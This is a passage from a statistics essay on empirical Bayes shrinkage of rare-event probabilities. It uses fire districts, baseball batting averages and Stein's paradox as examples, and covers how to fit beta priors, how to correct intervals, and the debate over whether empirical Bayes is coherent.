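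The fit depends only on the ratio of the hyperparameters, so priors with the same mean fit the record equally well. Beta(0.1, 4.9), Beta(1, 49) and Beta(10, 490) all have a mean of 2%, but the resulting estimates for district B are 8.9%, 5.0% and 2.5%.

A record of 6,000 districts with one day each has as many district-days as a record of 200 districts with 30 days each. It would give a slightly better estimate of the mean, with a standard error of 0.18 percentage points instead of 0.23, but only the record with 30 days per district contains any information about M.

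Giving M a prior distribution of its own does not avoid this problem. *Data-dependent Posterior Propriety of Bayesian Beta-Binomial-Logit Model* (Tak and Morris, 2015) studies several vague, improper distributions for M. None of them gives a valid posterior if every location has either no events or an event on every day, which is always true with one day per location. The most common ones need at least two locations that each have some days with events and some without. The paper also reports that earlier papers and a standard textbook stated the conditions wrongly, so getting an answer from a program does not prove that the posterior is valid. A proper distribution for M does give a valid posterior, but with one day per location the data add no information about M.

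Predictors can help identify the extra variance, but not always. *Marginal Estimation of Parameter Driven Binomial Time Series Models* (2016) shows for a related logistic-normal model that yes-or-no data cannot identify this variance when the predictors take only as many distinct values as the model has coefficients. This problem disappears with two or more trials per observation.

*Learning Populations of Parameters* (2017) shows that t trials per unit allow accurate estimates of the first t moments of the distribution of probabilities. One day per district is therefore enough to estimate the mean, and two days are enough to estimate the mean and variance, which determine a beta prior. For rare events, though, two days are too few in practice. Among 3,000 districts with two days each, about 2.4 would be expected to have a fire on both days under Beta(1, 49), compared with about 1.2 if every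 district had the same 2% probability, and this difference is too small to detect reliably.

A forecaster who does not want to assume a beta shape needs even longer histories. Vinayak, Kong and colleagues (2019) studied how well the distribution of probabilities can be recovered from many units when each has only a few trials (t), in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation for Learning Populations of Parameters*. Treating raw frequencies as the true probabilities leaves an error proportional to 1/√t, even with unlimited units. Maximum likelihood without a beta assumption has a smaller error, which falls as the number of units grows, but only very slowly once t exceeds a small multiple of the logarithm of that number.

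Many days from a single location are not enough to fit the prior either. Nguyen, Pal and Dang (2026) prove in *A Revisit to Point Estimation Through the Empirical Bayes Method* that the likelihood of one binomial count has no maximum at finite, positive α and β. If the prior were fitted to district B alone, it would concentrate ever more tightly on B's own 10%, and the pooled estimate would also be 10%. The method of moments also has no usable solution for a single count. They then tried a prior with one free parameter, Beta(c, c). The resulting estimate had a higher worst-case squared error than the raw frequency at every tested record length of six trials or more.

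These results are correct, but they are not evidence against pooling across districts. Nguyen and colleagues fit the prior to the same single count it is supposed to improve, and do not test a prior fitted to many locations. They also acknowledge that empirical Bayes tends to work well when there are enough parameters to estimate together. Their proof is a good reason to distrust any software that supposedly fits both hyperparameters to one place's total.

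### What a useful record contains

A useful record covers many locations, with repeated days in each. Even a record of 200 districts with 30 days each leaves M uncertain. If the true value is 50, the moment estimate would fall between roughly 35 and 80 in about two out of three such records. With the mean held at 2%, raising M from 35 to 80 would lower B's estimate from 5.7% to 4.2% and raise A's from 1.1% to 1.5%. These differences are tolerable for a daily forecast, but a forecaster who treats the fitted M as known ignores this uncertainty.

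Leaving out quiet days distorts the base rate, and leaving out quiet locations distorts M as well. A forecaster who builds the record from a list of fires may lose every district without a fire. In the example, about 124 of the 200 districts would disappear. The other 76 would have 120 fires in 2,280 days, a frequency of 5.3%, compared with the true mean of 2%. Their counts would also vary less than binomial counts with a probability of 5.3%, so the fitted M would be infinite and the forecaster would conclude that all districts are equally dangerous. Restoring the zeros is safer when a list of all districts exists. If the missing districts cannot be recovered, the forecaster can use the estimators that Tripathi and colleagues give for a beta-binomial without its zeros.

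The event must also mean the same thing in the record as in the forecast. If the record counts only fires above one hectare, and these are a quarter of all fires, its base rate will be far too low for forecasting fires of any size. The locations must be similar in size too. A department made up of ten average districts has at least one fire on about 18% of days if the fires are independent, so a prior fitted to departments would give probabilities far too high for districts. The forecast period must also be the same length, and the fit assumes that the record labels each day correctly.

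### Priors with alpha below 1

With very rare events, the fitted α is often below 1, so the beta density rises without limit as p approaches zero. Beta(0.2, 9.8) has the same 2% mean as the example's prior but a strength of only 10 days. Under this prior, half of the districts have a daily probability below about 0.2%, and more than a quarter have one below 0.01%, or less than one fire in 27 years. The mean is still 2% because about one district in eight has a probability above 5%.

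A prior with a small α makes forecasts for quiet districts very sensitive to their first fire. For a given number of days, the estimate after one fire is (α+1)/α times the estimate after none. This factor is 2 when α = 1, 6 when α = 0.2, and 101 when α = 0.01.

Xue, Zito and Miller (2024), in *Improved control of Dirichlet location and scale near the boundary*, show how a beta prior chosen by hand can go wrong. They take an expected probability of 0.1% and a prior strength of 10, which gives Beta(0.01, 9.99). This prior puts half of its probability below 10⁻³¹, even though a strength of 10 looks weak. They calculate that when the true probability is 0.1%, the same as the prior mean, a 95% posterior interval based on 100 trials contains it only about 10% of the time.

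The reason is that 100 trials at 0.1% produce no event about 90% of the time. After such a record, the interval runs from zero to about 0.003%, far below the true 0.1%. District A does not have this problem, since its prior has α = 1 and its 95% interval after 30 days without an event runs from zero to 3.7%, which includes the average district's 2%.

Xue and colleagues propose fixing the prior's strength or variance, then choosing the beta distribution with the highest density at the expected probability. This gives much better coverage over a wide range of true probabilities. However, for an expected probability of 0.1% and a strength of 10, their rule gives roughly Beta(0.23, 9.77), whose mean is 2.3%. Before any local data arrive, a forecast from this prior would be 23 times the base rate. The rule is therefore better suited to intervals for a single unknown probability than to pooled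 forecasts, where the prior mean must match the base rate.

The 10% figure also assumes one fixed true probability. If the probabilities of many districts really followed Beta(0.01, 9.99), the 95% intervals would contain 95% of them, because nearly all would be practically zero. A small fitted α is therefore not necessarily an error, but it implies that many locations will almost never have an event. The forecaster should check this against the longest histories available. If most of the supposedly safe districts have a fire within a few years, the beta shape is wrong near zero, and the forecasts for quiet districts will be too low.

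## Whether a prior may be taken from data

The forecasts for districts A, B and C treat Beta(1, 49) as known, although the forecaster estimated it from a limited record. The British statistician Dennis Lindley objected to this practice on principle. Morris (1983), in *Parametric Empirical Bayes Inference*, quotes a remark of Lindley's from 1969 that "there is no one less Bayesian than an empirical Bayesian". Polson, Sokolov and Zantedeschi (2026), in *An Old Look at Empirical Bayes*, spell out the argument behind it, which runs roughly as follows:

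1. A prior must be fixed before the data arrive.
2. Empirical Bayes looks at the data and then picks the prior.
3. The same data therefore count twice, once in choosing the prior and again in updating it.
4. The result looks like a posterior, but it does not follow from any coherent set of beliefs about the probabilities and the data.

The requirement that a prior come first means only that it must be chosen before seeing the data used to update it. The requirement is natural if a prior is a rational person's degree of belief in a hypothesis before testing it, a view that *Empirical Bayes Methods, Evidentialism, and the Inferential Roles They Play* (Shetty, Brittan and Bandyopadhyay, 2024) describes. A forecaster who has studied 199 districts before opening the file on district B should let those 199 shape B's prior, but should not use B's own days to choose it. Bayes' rule even requires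 learning from the other districts if the forecaster starts out unsure about α and β.

Empirical Bayes does pick the prior from data, and B's days are often among them. Whether this counts them twice is less obvious than it seems, because full Bayes also uses them in two places. Full Bayes gives α and β a distribution of their own and computes

posterior of B's probability = average of Beta(α+3, β+27) over the distribution of α and β given all 200 records.

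B's three fires appear in both the beta distribution and the 200 records, but they are not counted twice, because a calculation that uses B's record only once gives the same posterior. The other 199 records determine the distribution of α and β, averaging Beta(α, β) over that distribution gives B's prior, and B's record then updates this prior. The plug-in method replaces the distribution of α and β with a single fitted pair, and it has no equivalent calculation that uses B's record only once. It is incoherent because it treats an estimate as a known value, not because it uses B's days in two places.

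The last step of the argument is partly right. Deely and Lindley's *Bayes Empirical Bayes* (1981) shows that some empirical Bayes procedures give the same answer as some prior would, while others match no prior. Polson and colleagues add that switching from maximum likelihood to the method of moments changes the answer even though the data are the same, which should not happen in a coherent analysis. Morris thinks Lindley's criticism may apply less to models that assume a shape for the prior, such as the beta-binomial, than to Robbins's original method, which left the shape open.

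### Leaving the district out of the record

A forecaster can avoid the double use by fitting the prior to data that exclude the district being estimated, such as records from other districts. This makes almost no difference in a large record. If B is one of the 200 districts in the example, leaving it out lowers the fitted mean from 2.00% to 1.96%, raises M from 50 to 51, and lowers B's estimate from 5.0% to 4.9%.

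In a small record, leaving a district out of the fit can change its estimate a lot. In the earlier 20-district record, one district, here called B, had three fires and another had two. With all 20 districts in the fit, M was 198 and B's estimate was 3.1%. The other 19 districts had nine fires in total, and their counts vary less than expected from chance alone. Fitting only those 19 therefore gives an infinite M, and B's estimate drops to their average, 1.6%.

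Neither figure is very reliable, because most of the evidence that districts differ comes from B alone, and excluding B leads the forecaster to conclude that all districts are identical. Fitting the prior to a separate reference record avoids using the same data twice, but the fitted prior still contains error, and in small records this error is the bigger problem.

### What a plug-in interval leaves out

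The prior strength M matters most for districts far from the average. In the table, the prior mean stays at 2% and only M varies. The intervals contain 95% of B's posterior if the stated M is correct.

| Prior strength M | Estimate for A | Estimate for B | 95% interval for B | Estimate for C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.8% | 6.8% | 1.7% to 15% | 9.5% |
| 50 | 1.25% | 5.0% | 1.4% to 10.7% | 8.9% |
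| 200 | 1.7% | 3.0% | 1.2% to 5.6% | 6.8% |

The interval for M = 200 does not contain the estimate for M = 20. A forecaster who fits M = 50 and reports an interval of 1.4% to 10.7% ignores this variation across values of M, no matter how weak the evidence for 50 is. Forecasts for a whole season are even more sensitive to M. The chance of at least one fire in A over 90 days is 34% if M = 20 and 74% if M = 200.

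The missing uncertainty can be written as a separate term. For any district,

variance of p = average variance of p for given α and β + variance of the pooled estimate as α and β vary.

A plug-in interval includes only the first term. If the prior mean is known, the second term equals (y/n − μ)² times the variance of the weight M/(M+n). Tak and colleagues use a term of this form in their software for beta-binomial models. The second term is large for B, whose frequency is 8 percentage points above the prior mean, and small for A, whose frequency is 2 points below it.

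Suppose the three values of M in the table are equally likely given the record. Averaging over them gives B almost the same estimate, 4.9%, but raises its standard deviation from 2.4 to 3.0 points and the top of its interval from 10.7% to 12.6%. The plug-in interval would contain B's true probability about 92% of the time instead of 95%. The standard deviation also rises for C, despite its long history, by about a fifth, from 1.5 to 1.8 points.

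The error is worse when the fitted M is infinite, because the plug-in interval then shrinks to a single value. This happens with about one in five records of 12 fires in 20 differing districts, so nominal 95% intervals can cover the truth at most about 80% of the time across all such records.

Morris (2008), in *Comment*, reports similar shortfalls from a simulation of success rates at 15 heart transplant hospitals. Four methods based on maximum likelihood and related techniques produced nominal 95% intervals that contained the true rates only 60% to 90% of the time. Two methods that accounted for uncertainty in the hyperparameters reached or came close to 95%.

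### Correcting the intervals

Morris's 1983 corrections are simplest for normally distributed data with equal variances. The plug-in weight on the prior mean is too large on average, so Morris multiplies it by (k−3)/(k−1), where k is the number of groups. This factor is 0.89 for 20 groups and 0.99 for 200. The interval correction adds the missing variance term. In this model, the variance of the weight is about 2/(k−3) times the weight squared, so its standard deviation is about 34% of the weight with 20 groups and 10% with 200.

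Nan Laird and Thomas Louis proposed a correction by simulation in 1987, known as a parametric bootstrap. In the fire example it would work as follows:

1. Draw a daily probability for every district from the fitted beta prior, and simulate its fires.
2. Fit α and β to the simulated record.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times, which gives 1,000 fitted priors.
4. Update each of these priors with B's real record, and average the 1,000 posteriors.

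The spread among the fitted priors estimates the uncertainty about the true prior. However, the simulation starts from the prior fitted to the original data, so it works poorly when that fit is bad. If the fitted M is infinite, all the simulated districts have the same event probability, and most small simulated records would give an infinite M again.

Simulation can also test an interval method. The software by Tak and colleagues generates artificial records from the fitted model, computes intervals for each, and counts how often they contain the probabilities that produced the data. This helps check the width of the intervals, but it can't detect a wrong model, because the artificial data come from that model.

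### A distribution over the hyperparameters

Lindley's remedy, developed with Deely, was to put a prior on the hyperparameters and compute the full posterior. They called this "Bayes empirical Bayes". I. J. Good had already described plug-in empirical Bayes as an approximation to full Bayes that works when many groups supply information about the hyperparameters. By Bayes' rule, the posterior of α and β is proportional to their prior times the likelihood of the whole reference record. If that prior is nearly flat, the maximum likelihood estimates lie near the peak of the posterior. If the peak is also narrow, using it alone gives nearly the same answer as averaging over the posterior.

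The fire example supports this reading. With 200 districts, the fitted M typically ranges from about 35 to 80, and this variation adds only about 5% to B's standard deviation. In a larger case, Polson and colleagues say that full Bayes gives nearly the same answers as William DuMouchel's method for finding unexpected side effects in reports on thousands of drug-event combinations.

Full Bayes is also easy to compute for a beta-binomial model, since there are only two hyperparameters. The forecaster can lay a grid over the prior mean μ and M, for example with 100 values of each, multiply the likelihood at each point by the hyperprior there, and rescale the products into weights that sum to 1. B's estimate is then the weighted average of (Mμ+3)/(M+30) over the grid, which takes a laptop seconds at most.

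Choosing the prior for M is harder. For the record of 12 fires in which no district had more than two, a flat prior on 1/M raised the estimate for three fires in 30 days from 2% to about 4.5%. A prior that treats every doubling of M between 5 and 500 as equally likely gives about 3.6%. Both priors are reasonable, and the record is too small to decide between them. With 200 districts, the same two priors would give B estimates only about 0.3 points apart.

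Full Bayes only moves the arbitrary choice up a level, as an empirical Bayesian could object, but the plug-in method also makes a choice by giving no weight to any value of M except its estimate. The full calculation shows how much the answer depends on M. Gelman argues that hierarchical Bayes has absorbed empirical Bayes over the past few decades and given it the coherent theory it lacked. For the beta-binomial, the plug-in estimate is good enough for tomorrow's forecast when the record is large. Full Bayes is better when the record is small or the forecaster wants to report intervals.

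### The dispute of 2026

Polson and colleagues revived the old objection in May 2026, before an invited lecture on empirical Bayes that the computer scientist and statistician David Blei was due to give in Boston. They say they based their criticism on the announced summary and earlier papers. *A Fresh Look at Empirical Bayes* (Blei, 2026), the preview of the lecture, announces three extensions: to data with a structure such as rows and columns or positions on a map, to models that exist only as simulators, and to combining experiments with observational studies.

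Most of the argument concerns structured data, which Wu, Weinstein and Blei (2025) discuss in detail in *Bayesian Empirical Bayes*. They begin with exchangeability, the judgement that relabelling the districts would not change what one expects of them. De Finetti's theorem implies that an infinite sequence of exchangeable probabilities behaves as if someone had first drawn a prior at random and then drawn every probability from it. Similar theorems hold for other symmetries, such as when shifting every location on a map would not change what one expects. Wu and colleagues use the relevant theorem to find the form of the prior, then fit the prior by exact or approximate maximum likelihood, sometimes with a neural network.

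Polson and colleagues object to the name "Bayesian empirical Bayes" because Deely and Lindley put a distribution on the unknown prior, whereas Wu and colleagues fit a single prior. They also point out that the theorems give the form of the prior but not a way to estimate it from limited data. They expect intervals to be too narrow whenever the sample is small relative to the complexity of the prior. Because full Bayes now takes a similar amount of computation, they see little reason to fit a single prior instead.

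Wu and colleagues accept much of this description. They call their method a point-estimate approximation to the full posterior and say it continues Deely and Lindley's work. They justify the approximation because it is easier to compute and because they expect the posterior over priors to concentrate around the true prior as data accumulate. They list how much data is needed as an open question. The two sides therefore agree on what the method computes but disagree about whether the approximation is acceptable and deserves to be called Bayesian.

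Neither side has settled whether the intervals are reliable. Wu and colleagues mainly report squared errors. In one example, the classical version of their method cuts the error in a noisy image of a handwritten digit by about two-thirds, and versions that use the rows and columns do even better. These results show that the point estimates are good, but they do not test the intervals. Polson and colleagues rely on theory and on results for simpler models, and do not measure the coverage of Blei's methods. Their argument about computation is convincing for two hyperparameters but less so for a neural network. They acknowledge that sampling with the horseshoe, the prior they favour, can be slow in high dimensions. They also acknowledge that empirical Bayes is still used for one of the horseshoe's parameters because a prior for it is hard to specify.

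Blei's proposal for observational studies is the closest to fire forecasting with a separate reference record. Such studies can be biased, so researchers first collect calibration studies in which the true effect is known to be zero, and any effect found is due to bias or chance. They then fit a distribution of bias to these results and use it to help correct other studies. Polson and colleagues call this "coherent and elegant", but object that the intervals ignore the uncertainty in the fitted distribution. According to the preview, the method recovers both the bias distribution and the true effect as the number of studies grows. Both claims can be true, since the objection is about cases with few calibration studies.

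### Prediction sets that tolerate a wrong prior

A different response is to use borrowed information only where a mistake in it can't invalidate the result. Bersson and Hoff (2023), in *Frequentist Prediction Sets for Species Abundance using Indirect Information*, do this for bird sightings in North Carolina counties. For each county, they build a list of species that has at least a chosen probability, such as 95%, of including the next bird seen. Some counties have few sightings, so they fit a Dirichlet prior, which extends the beta to more than two categories, to data from neighbouring counties.

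The prior determines only the order in which species join the list. To decide whether a species belongs on it, the forecaster assumes the next bird is of that species and adds it to the county's count. The forecaster then computes the share of all these birds that belong to that species or to ones ranked no higher. If the share is above 5%, the species goes on the list. Because the shares come from the county's own sightings, the 95% guarantee holds for any ranking, as long as the forecaster did not use that county's data to fit the prior. A bad prior only makes the list longer than necessary.

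A good prior can help substantially when data are scarce. In simulations with 10 sightings, lists that used accurate outside information were up to about 80% shorter than lists based on county data alone. With 150 species, they were about 15% shorter at 100 sightings, and there was little difference at 1,000.

For a yes-or-no event, the method offers much less. District A had no fires in 30 days. Its list for tomorrow would contain only "no fire", because supposing a fire would give a share of 1/31, or 3.2%. The lists for B and C would contain both outcomes, since their shares would be 4/31 (12.9%) and 31/301 (10.3%). The prior doesn't affect these results, because "no fire" ranks first in all three districts with or without it. The guarantee also covers the next outcome, not the daily probability, so a forecaster who needs to tell 2% from 5% still has to rely on the fitted prior.

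## What pooling improves and what it does not

Relying on the fitted prior biases the estimates. If district B's true daily probability of fire is 10%, pooled estimates from 30-day records will average 5%. Pooling still improves the estimates for most districts because it removes more random error than it adds in bias, but it makes the estimates for a few districts worse.

### Trading variance for bias

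The expected squared error of any estimate is its variance plus the square of its bias. Vassend, Sober and Fitelson, in *The Philosophical Significance of Stein's Paradox*, use this identity to explain why moving estimates toward a common value can make them more accurate overall. A district's own frequency has no bias, so its expected squared error is just its variance, p(1−p)/n. The pooled estimate gives that frequency a weight of w = n/(n+M), and its expected squared error is

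w² × p(1−p)/n + (1−w)² × (p−μ)².

The first term is the variance, which pooling always reduces. The second is the squared bias, which grows with the district's distance from the prior mean.

A district with a true probability of 5% and a 30-day record has a w of 0.375. The variance of its observed frequency is 0.05 × 0.95/30 = 0.00158. Pooling multiplies this by 0.375², which leaves 0.00022. It also adds a bias of five-eighths of the 3-point gap between 5% and the prior mean of 2%, or 1.9 points, whose square is 0.00035. The mean squared error is then 0.00057, about a third of what it was without pooling.

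The table gives the same calculation for other districts. The typical error is the square root of the expected squared error, in percentage points.

| True daily probability | Average pooled estimate | Typical error, own frequency | Typical error, pooled estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.3% | 0.6 | 1.2 |
| 2% | 2.0% | 2.6 | 1.0 |
| 5% | 3.1% | 4.0 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 5.0% | 5.5 | 5.4 |
| 20% | 8.8% | 7.3 | 11.6 |

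With 30-day records, pooling reduces the expected error for any district whose true probability is between about 0.4% and 10.2%. Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, this range includes 83% of districts. About 33 of the 200 districts are below it and about one is above it.

Averaged over the prior, the squared error of the pooled estimate is n/(n+M) times that of the district's own frequency, or 37.5% after 30 days and 86% after 300. By the same average, the district's own frequency is a better forecast than the common 2% once n exceeds M, here after 50 days. These figures are for a known prior, and errors in fitting it reduce the gain.

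Bias here means the average error among districts with the same true probability. A forecaster, however, knows a district's record and has to estimate its true probability. Under the model, districts that had three fires in 30 days have an average true probability of 5%, so the pooled estimate is right on average and the raw estimate of 10% is double that average. Vassend and colleagues illustrate the difference with two regression lines, an idea that goes back to Francis Galton. One line predicts the observation from the true value. Shrinkage approximates the other line, which predicts the true value from the observation.

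### The James-Stein result

The calculation above depends on a prior, but in 1956 Charles Stein proved a more surprising result that requires none. Suppose someone observes k independent quantities, each normally distributed around its own unknown mean with the same known variance. The obvious estimate of each mean is the observation itself. Stein measured total error as the sum of the squared errors over all k means. An estimator is admissible if no other has an expected total error at least as low for all possible true means and lower for some. *A Geometrical Explanation of Stein Shrinkage* (2012) states Stein's theorem that the obvious estimator is admissible if and only if k is at most 2. With three or more means, some other estimator always has a lower expected total error.

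Stein and Willard James published a simple one in 1961. Efron and Morris (1975), in *Data Analysis Using Stein's Estimator and its Generalizations*, write it as follows for observations X with variance 1:

estimate = guess + [1 − (k−2)/S] × (X − guess),

where S is the sum of the squared distances between the observations and the guesses. The expected total error of the raw observations is k. The James-Stein estimator's is below k whatever the true means are, and falls to 2 if all the guesses are exactly right. With 18 means, the error could therefore fall from 18 to 2. If the guesses are far off, S is large and the estimates hardly move.

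The formula is closely related to empirical Bayes. If the true means vary around the guesses with variance τ², the best weight on the guess is 1/(1+τ²), and (k−2)/S is an unbiased estimate of that weight. This weight plays the same role as M/(M+n) in the beta-binomial model. A forecaster without a guess can use the average of the observations, but then k−3 replaces k−2 and the guarantee needs at least four means.

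When S is very small, the bracket in the original formula becomes negative and can push the estimates far past the guess. *Statistical Decision Theory Respecting Stochastic Dominance* (2023) simulated the total error 100 million times with three true means of zero. James-Stein had the lower average error but a slightly higher chance of a very large error. Setting the bracket to zero whenever it is negative appeared to remove this problem.

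Stein's result is often called a paradox because the quantities need not have anything to do with each other. Vassend and colleagues repeat an example by Efron and Morris in which the share of foreign cars in Chicago joins the batting averages of 18 baseball players. Shrinking all 19 numbers toward their average lowers the expected total error. The estimates also depend on which share is recorded. If 40% of sampled cars are foreign, the estimate moves down toward the overall average of 27%. If the statistician instead records the 60% that are domestic, that estimate also moves down toward about 27%, so the two no longer add up to 100%. The beta-binomial avoids this contradiction as long as every district uses the same coding. Counting days without a fire turns the prior into Beta(49, 1) and gives district A a 98.75% chance of a day without a fire, which agrees with the 1.25% chance of a fire.

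### What carries over to counts of days

Stein's guarantee does not carry over to fire counts. A 30-day record can contain only 0 to 30 fires, and *Stein's paradox is impossible in problems with finite sample space* (1982) rules out the paradox when the number of possible records is finite. The case of one day per district shows why. If each district either burns every day or never does, the raw frequencies are exactly right. A rule that never does worse than the raw frequencies must therefore agree with them on every possible record, so it is the same rule.

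The pooled estimate is also admissible, meaning that no other estimator does at least as well for every set of probabilities and better for some. According to *The Bayesian Way* (2025), estimators derived from a prior have this property under standard conditions, which a fixed Beta(1, 49) prior meets. Neither method is therefore better for every set of probabilities. Pooling has the lower average error if the probabilities are spread roughly as the prior describes, which has to be checked against the reference record.

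Similar guarantees exist for other kinds of counts. Ali and Saleh (1991), in *Asymptotic Theory for Simultaneous Estimation of Binomial Means*, found that a Stein-type rule beats raw binomial frequencies uniformly in large-sample theory, but a month with an expected 0.6 fires is far from a large sample. For Poisson counts, which have no upper limit, Stoltenberg and Hjort (2019), in *Multivariate Estimation of Poisson Parameters*, derived estimators that always beat the raw counts under a measure of error that also penalizes mistakes in the total.

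### Eighteen baseball players

Efron and Morris tested the James-Stein estimator on the 18 players who also appear in Stan's case study. They took each player's batting average, the share of turns at bat that produced a hit, after the first 45 turns of the 1970 season and used it to predict his average for the rest of the season, usually several hundred more turns. Before shrinking the averages, they transformed them so that each was roughly normal with a variance of 1. The fitted rule kept 21% of each player's distance from the group average.

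Shrinking the raw averages reduced the total squared error on the transformed scale from 17.56 to 5.01 and improved the estimates for 15 of the 18 players. Thurman Munson's estimate moved much closer to his later average. He hit 17.8% at first, shrinkage raised his estimate to 24.4%, and he then hit 31.6%. Roberto Clemente, the best hitter in the group, was one of the three players whose estimates got worse. His early average was 40%, shrinkage lowered his estimate to 29%, and he hit 34.6% over the rest of the season.

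This is good evidence that early averages are too extreme, but the test is small and favourable. Efron and Morris say they chose their examples because they expected the method to work well on them. However, they deliberately included Clemente as a hard case, and they report that they suppressed no negative results.

Their second example is closer to the fire problem because the records differ in length. It covers toxoplasmosis, a parasitic infection, in 5,171 people from 36 cities in El Salvador. Each city's rate is the percentage by which its infections were above or below the number expected from its residents' ages. The city with the highest raw rate, 29% above expectation, also had the largest standard error, 30 percentage points. Pooling lowered its estimate to 3.5%, which moved it from first place to twelfth. The city with the second-highest raw rate, 21% above expectation, had a standard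 error of 4 points, and its estimate fell only to 19%.

Efron and Morris had measured the errors directly for baseball, but nobody knew the true infection rates, so they calculated the expected errors under the model. At the best estimate of the variance between cities, the expected squared error of the raw rates was almost five times that of the shrunken rates. The raw rates would have the smaller expected error only if the variance were more than five times that estimate. The conclusion therefore does not depend on an exact value for the variance, but it does assume that the model is right.

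### A full season of players

Brown (2008), in *In-Season Prediction of Batting Averages*, ran a much larger test on the 2005 season, using the first three months to predict the last three for every player with at least 11 turns at bat in each half. The fit used 567 players and the test covered 499. Most of the methods assumed normal distributions on a transformed scale, and the players' records varied widely in length.

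The players included pitchers, who are not chosen for their batting and averaged 15.3% in the first half, compared with 25.5% for everyone else. Brown first pooled all players, then treated pitchers and non-pitchers separately. The table shows each method's estimated squared error after subtracting the part due to chance in the second half. Errors in each column are relative to the error of the players' own first-half averages.

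| Method | All players together | Non-pitchers alone | Pitchers alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own average | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Group mean | 0.85 | 0.38 | 0.13 |
| Partial pooling, moments | 0.59 | 0.39 | 0.13 |
| Partial pooling, maximum likelihood | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.12 |
| James-Stein | 0.53 | 0.36 | 0.16 |
| Empirical Bayes without a normal prior | 0.51 | 0.37 | 0.21 |

A player's own average was the worst predictor in every column, worse even than predicting the same number for everyone. Brown's simulations confirmed this result but also showed that the smaller differences between the other methods could easily change from season to season.

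The poor result for maximum likelihood in the first column is a warning for fire forecasters, since this is the usual method for records of unequal length. The model assumes that record length is unrelated to ability, but better batters get more turns at bat. Maximum likelihood gives the longest records the most weight when estimating how much players differ. Those records belong to regular players, whose averages are close together, so the method underestimated the differences among all players and moved nearly every estimate to the same value. The same could happen if a fire service had watched its most dangerous districts the longest, as the records of B and C might suggest. Plotting frequency against record length is a simple check for this problem.

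Separating the pitchers removed most of this problem. Partial pooling then added little, because the group mean was about as good as any other method. Brown's figures imply that using the two group means would cut the total error to roughly 0.3 times that of the raw averages, compared with 0.51 times for the best method that ignored the groups. Separating the pitchers therefore helped more than any choice of formula. The choice of groups for fire districts deserves the same attention.

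Brown also estimated how long a record must be before a player's own average predicts better than the group mean. His estimates were about 3.6 months for all players together, a season and a half for non-pitchers, and more than three seasons for pitchers.

### Who loses from pooling

Pooling can reduce total error and still leave a large error in one location. For a district with a true probability of 20%, the pooled estimate after 30 days averages 8.8%, and pooling raises the typical error from 7.3 to 11.6 percentage points. Even if the district's record showed exactly 20%, pooling would pull the estimate below the true value. Efron and Morris calculated that the James-Stein estimator can multiply the expected squared error for a single mean by up to about k/4, where k is the number of means being estimated. With 18 players, the worst-case expected squared error was 4.6 times that of the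 raw average.

Pooling also makes estimates worse for districts that almost never burn. A district of bare rock has no fires, so its own frequency of 0% is exactly right, but its pooled estimate after 30 days is 1.25%. This error adds little to the Brier score, but it could matter if it led a fire service to station a crew there.

Vassend and colleagues conclude that the choice of estimator depends on one's goal. Someone who wants the lowest total error should shrink the estimates, but shrinking is not guaranteed to help someone who cares about each individual mean. They see this as a problem for Bayesians, whose estimates should not change just because several unrelated questions are combined. The conflict is real for cars and batting averages but much weaker for fire districts, because a forecaster has good reason to think that the districts' probabilities are related. If only its record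 distinguishes B from the other districts, the pooled 5% minimizes the expected squared error for B as well as for the region.

A forecaster who knows something about a district beyond its fire record may have reason to exempt it from pooling. Vassend and colleagues suggest leaving players known to be outstanding out of the shrinkage, and a district with a firing range that regularly starts fires could be treated the same way. The reason must come from outside the record, because exempting B merely for its three fires would restore the chance variation that pooling is meant to remove.

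### Limiting how far an estimate may move

Efron and Morris proposed a compromise for unusual cases that nobody has identified in advance. Their limited-translation rule uses the James-Stein estimate but keeps it within a set number of standard errors of the raw observation. For the 18 players, a limit of 0.68 standard errors cut the worst-case expected error for a single player from 4.6 times that of the raw average to 1.5 times, and kept 80% of the expected reduction in overall error.

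The limit raised Clemente's estimate from 29% to 35.1%, very close to the 34.6% he went on to hit, but lowered Munson's from 24.4% to 21.8%, further from his eventual 31.6%. Overall, the squared error of the raw averages was 3.0 times that of the limited rule and 3.5 times that of full shrinkage, so full shrinkage was more accurate. A slightly looser limit did better than both (the raw averages had 3.9 times its squared error), but 18 players are too few to choose a limit from.

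Such limits are harder to use for rare events. Applying the 0.68 limit to the fire records on the same transformed scale would raise B's estimate from 5.0% to 6.6%, which might be acceptable to protect a truly dangerous district. But it would also hold A's estimate at 0.4%, less than a third of the average probability among districts with A's record. This would bring back part of the problem with estimates of zero. A forecaster who mainly fears missing dangerous districts could limit only how far pooling lowers estimates.

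### Probabilities, spread and ranking

Pooled estimates are the best estimates for individual districts, but they understate how much districts differ. Under the Beta(1, 49) prior, the true probabilities have a standard deviation of 2.0 percentage points. After 30 days, the standard deviation is only 1.2 points for the pooled estimates, and 3.2 points for the raw frequencies because chance spreads them out.

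The fire service might want to know how many of the 200 districts have a daily probability above 5%. Under the prior, the true number is about 16. Counting raw frequencies above 5% gives about 28 districts, and counting pooled estimates above 5% gives about four. Adding up every district's posterior probability of exceeding 5% gives the right answer, about 16. That probability is 1.7% for a district with A's record and 44% for one with B's. The sum does not show which districts are above 5%.

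A third aim is to rank the districts. Pooling can change their order, and so correct a wrong one, only when their records differ in length. For example, a district with four fires in 30 days has a higher raw frequency than C (13.3% against 10%) but a lower pooled estimate (6.3% against 8.9%). The posteriors also give the probability that one district is more dangerous than another, which is about 94% for B over A and 91% for C over B.

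In 1998 Wei Shen and Thomas Louis proposed "triple-goal" estimates, which try to serve all three aims at once. *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology* (2011) describes the procedure, which would work as follows for the districts:

1. Average the posterior distributions of all 200 districts to estimate how the true probabilities are spread.
2. Calculate each district's expected rank and put the districts in that order.
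3. Divide the estimated distribution into 200 equally likely parts, and give the lowest district the middle value of the lowest part, the next district that of the second part, and so on.

The resulting set has a realistic spread and a sensible order, but the procedure works poorly for short records of rare events. About 124 districts would have no fires in 30 days and therefore identical posteriors, but the procedure would have to give them different probabilities in an arbitrary order. It also relies heavily on the prior, and *Prediction of Ordered Random Effects in a Simple Small Area Model* (2009) criticizes it as not robust for this reason. The pooled estimates are better for daily forecasts, and the same posteriors can be used to answer the other two questions separately.

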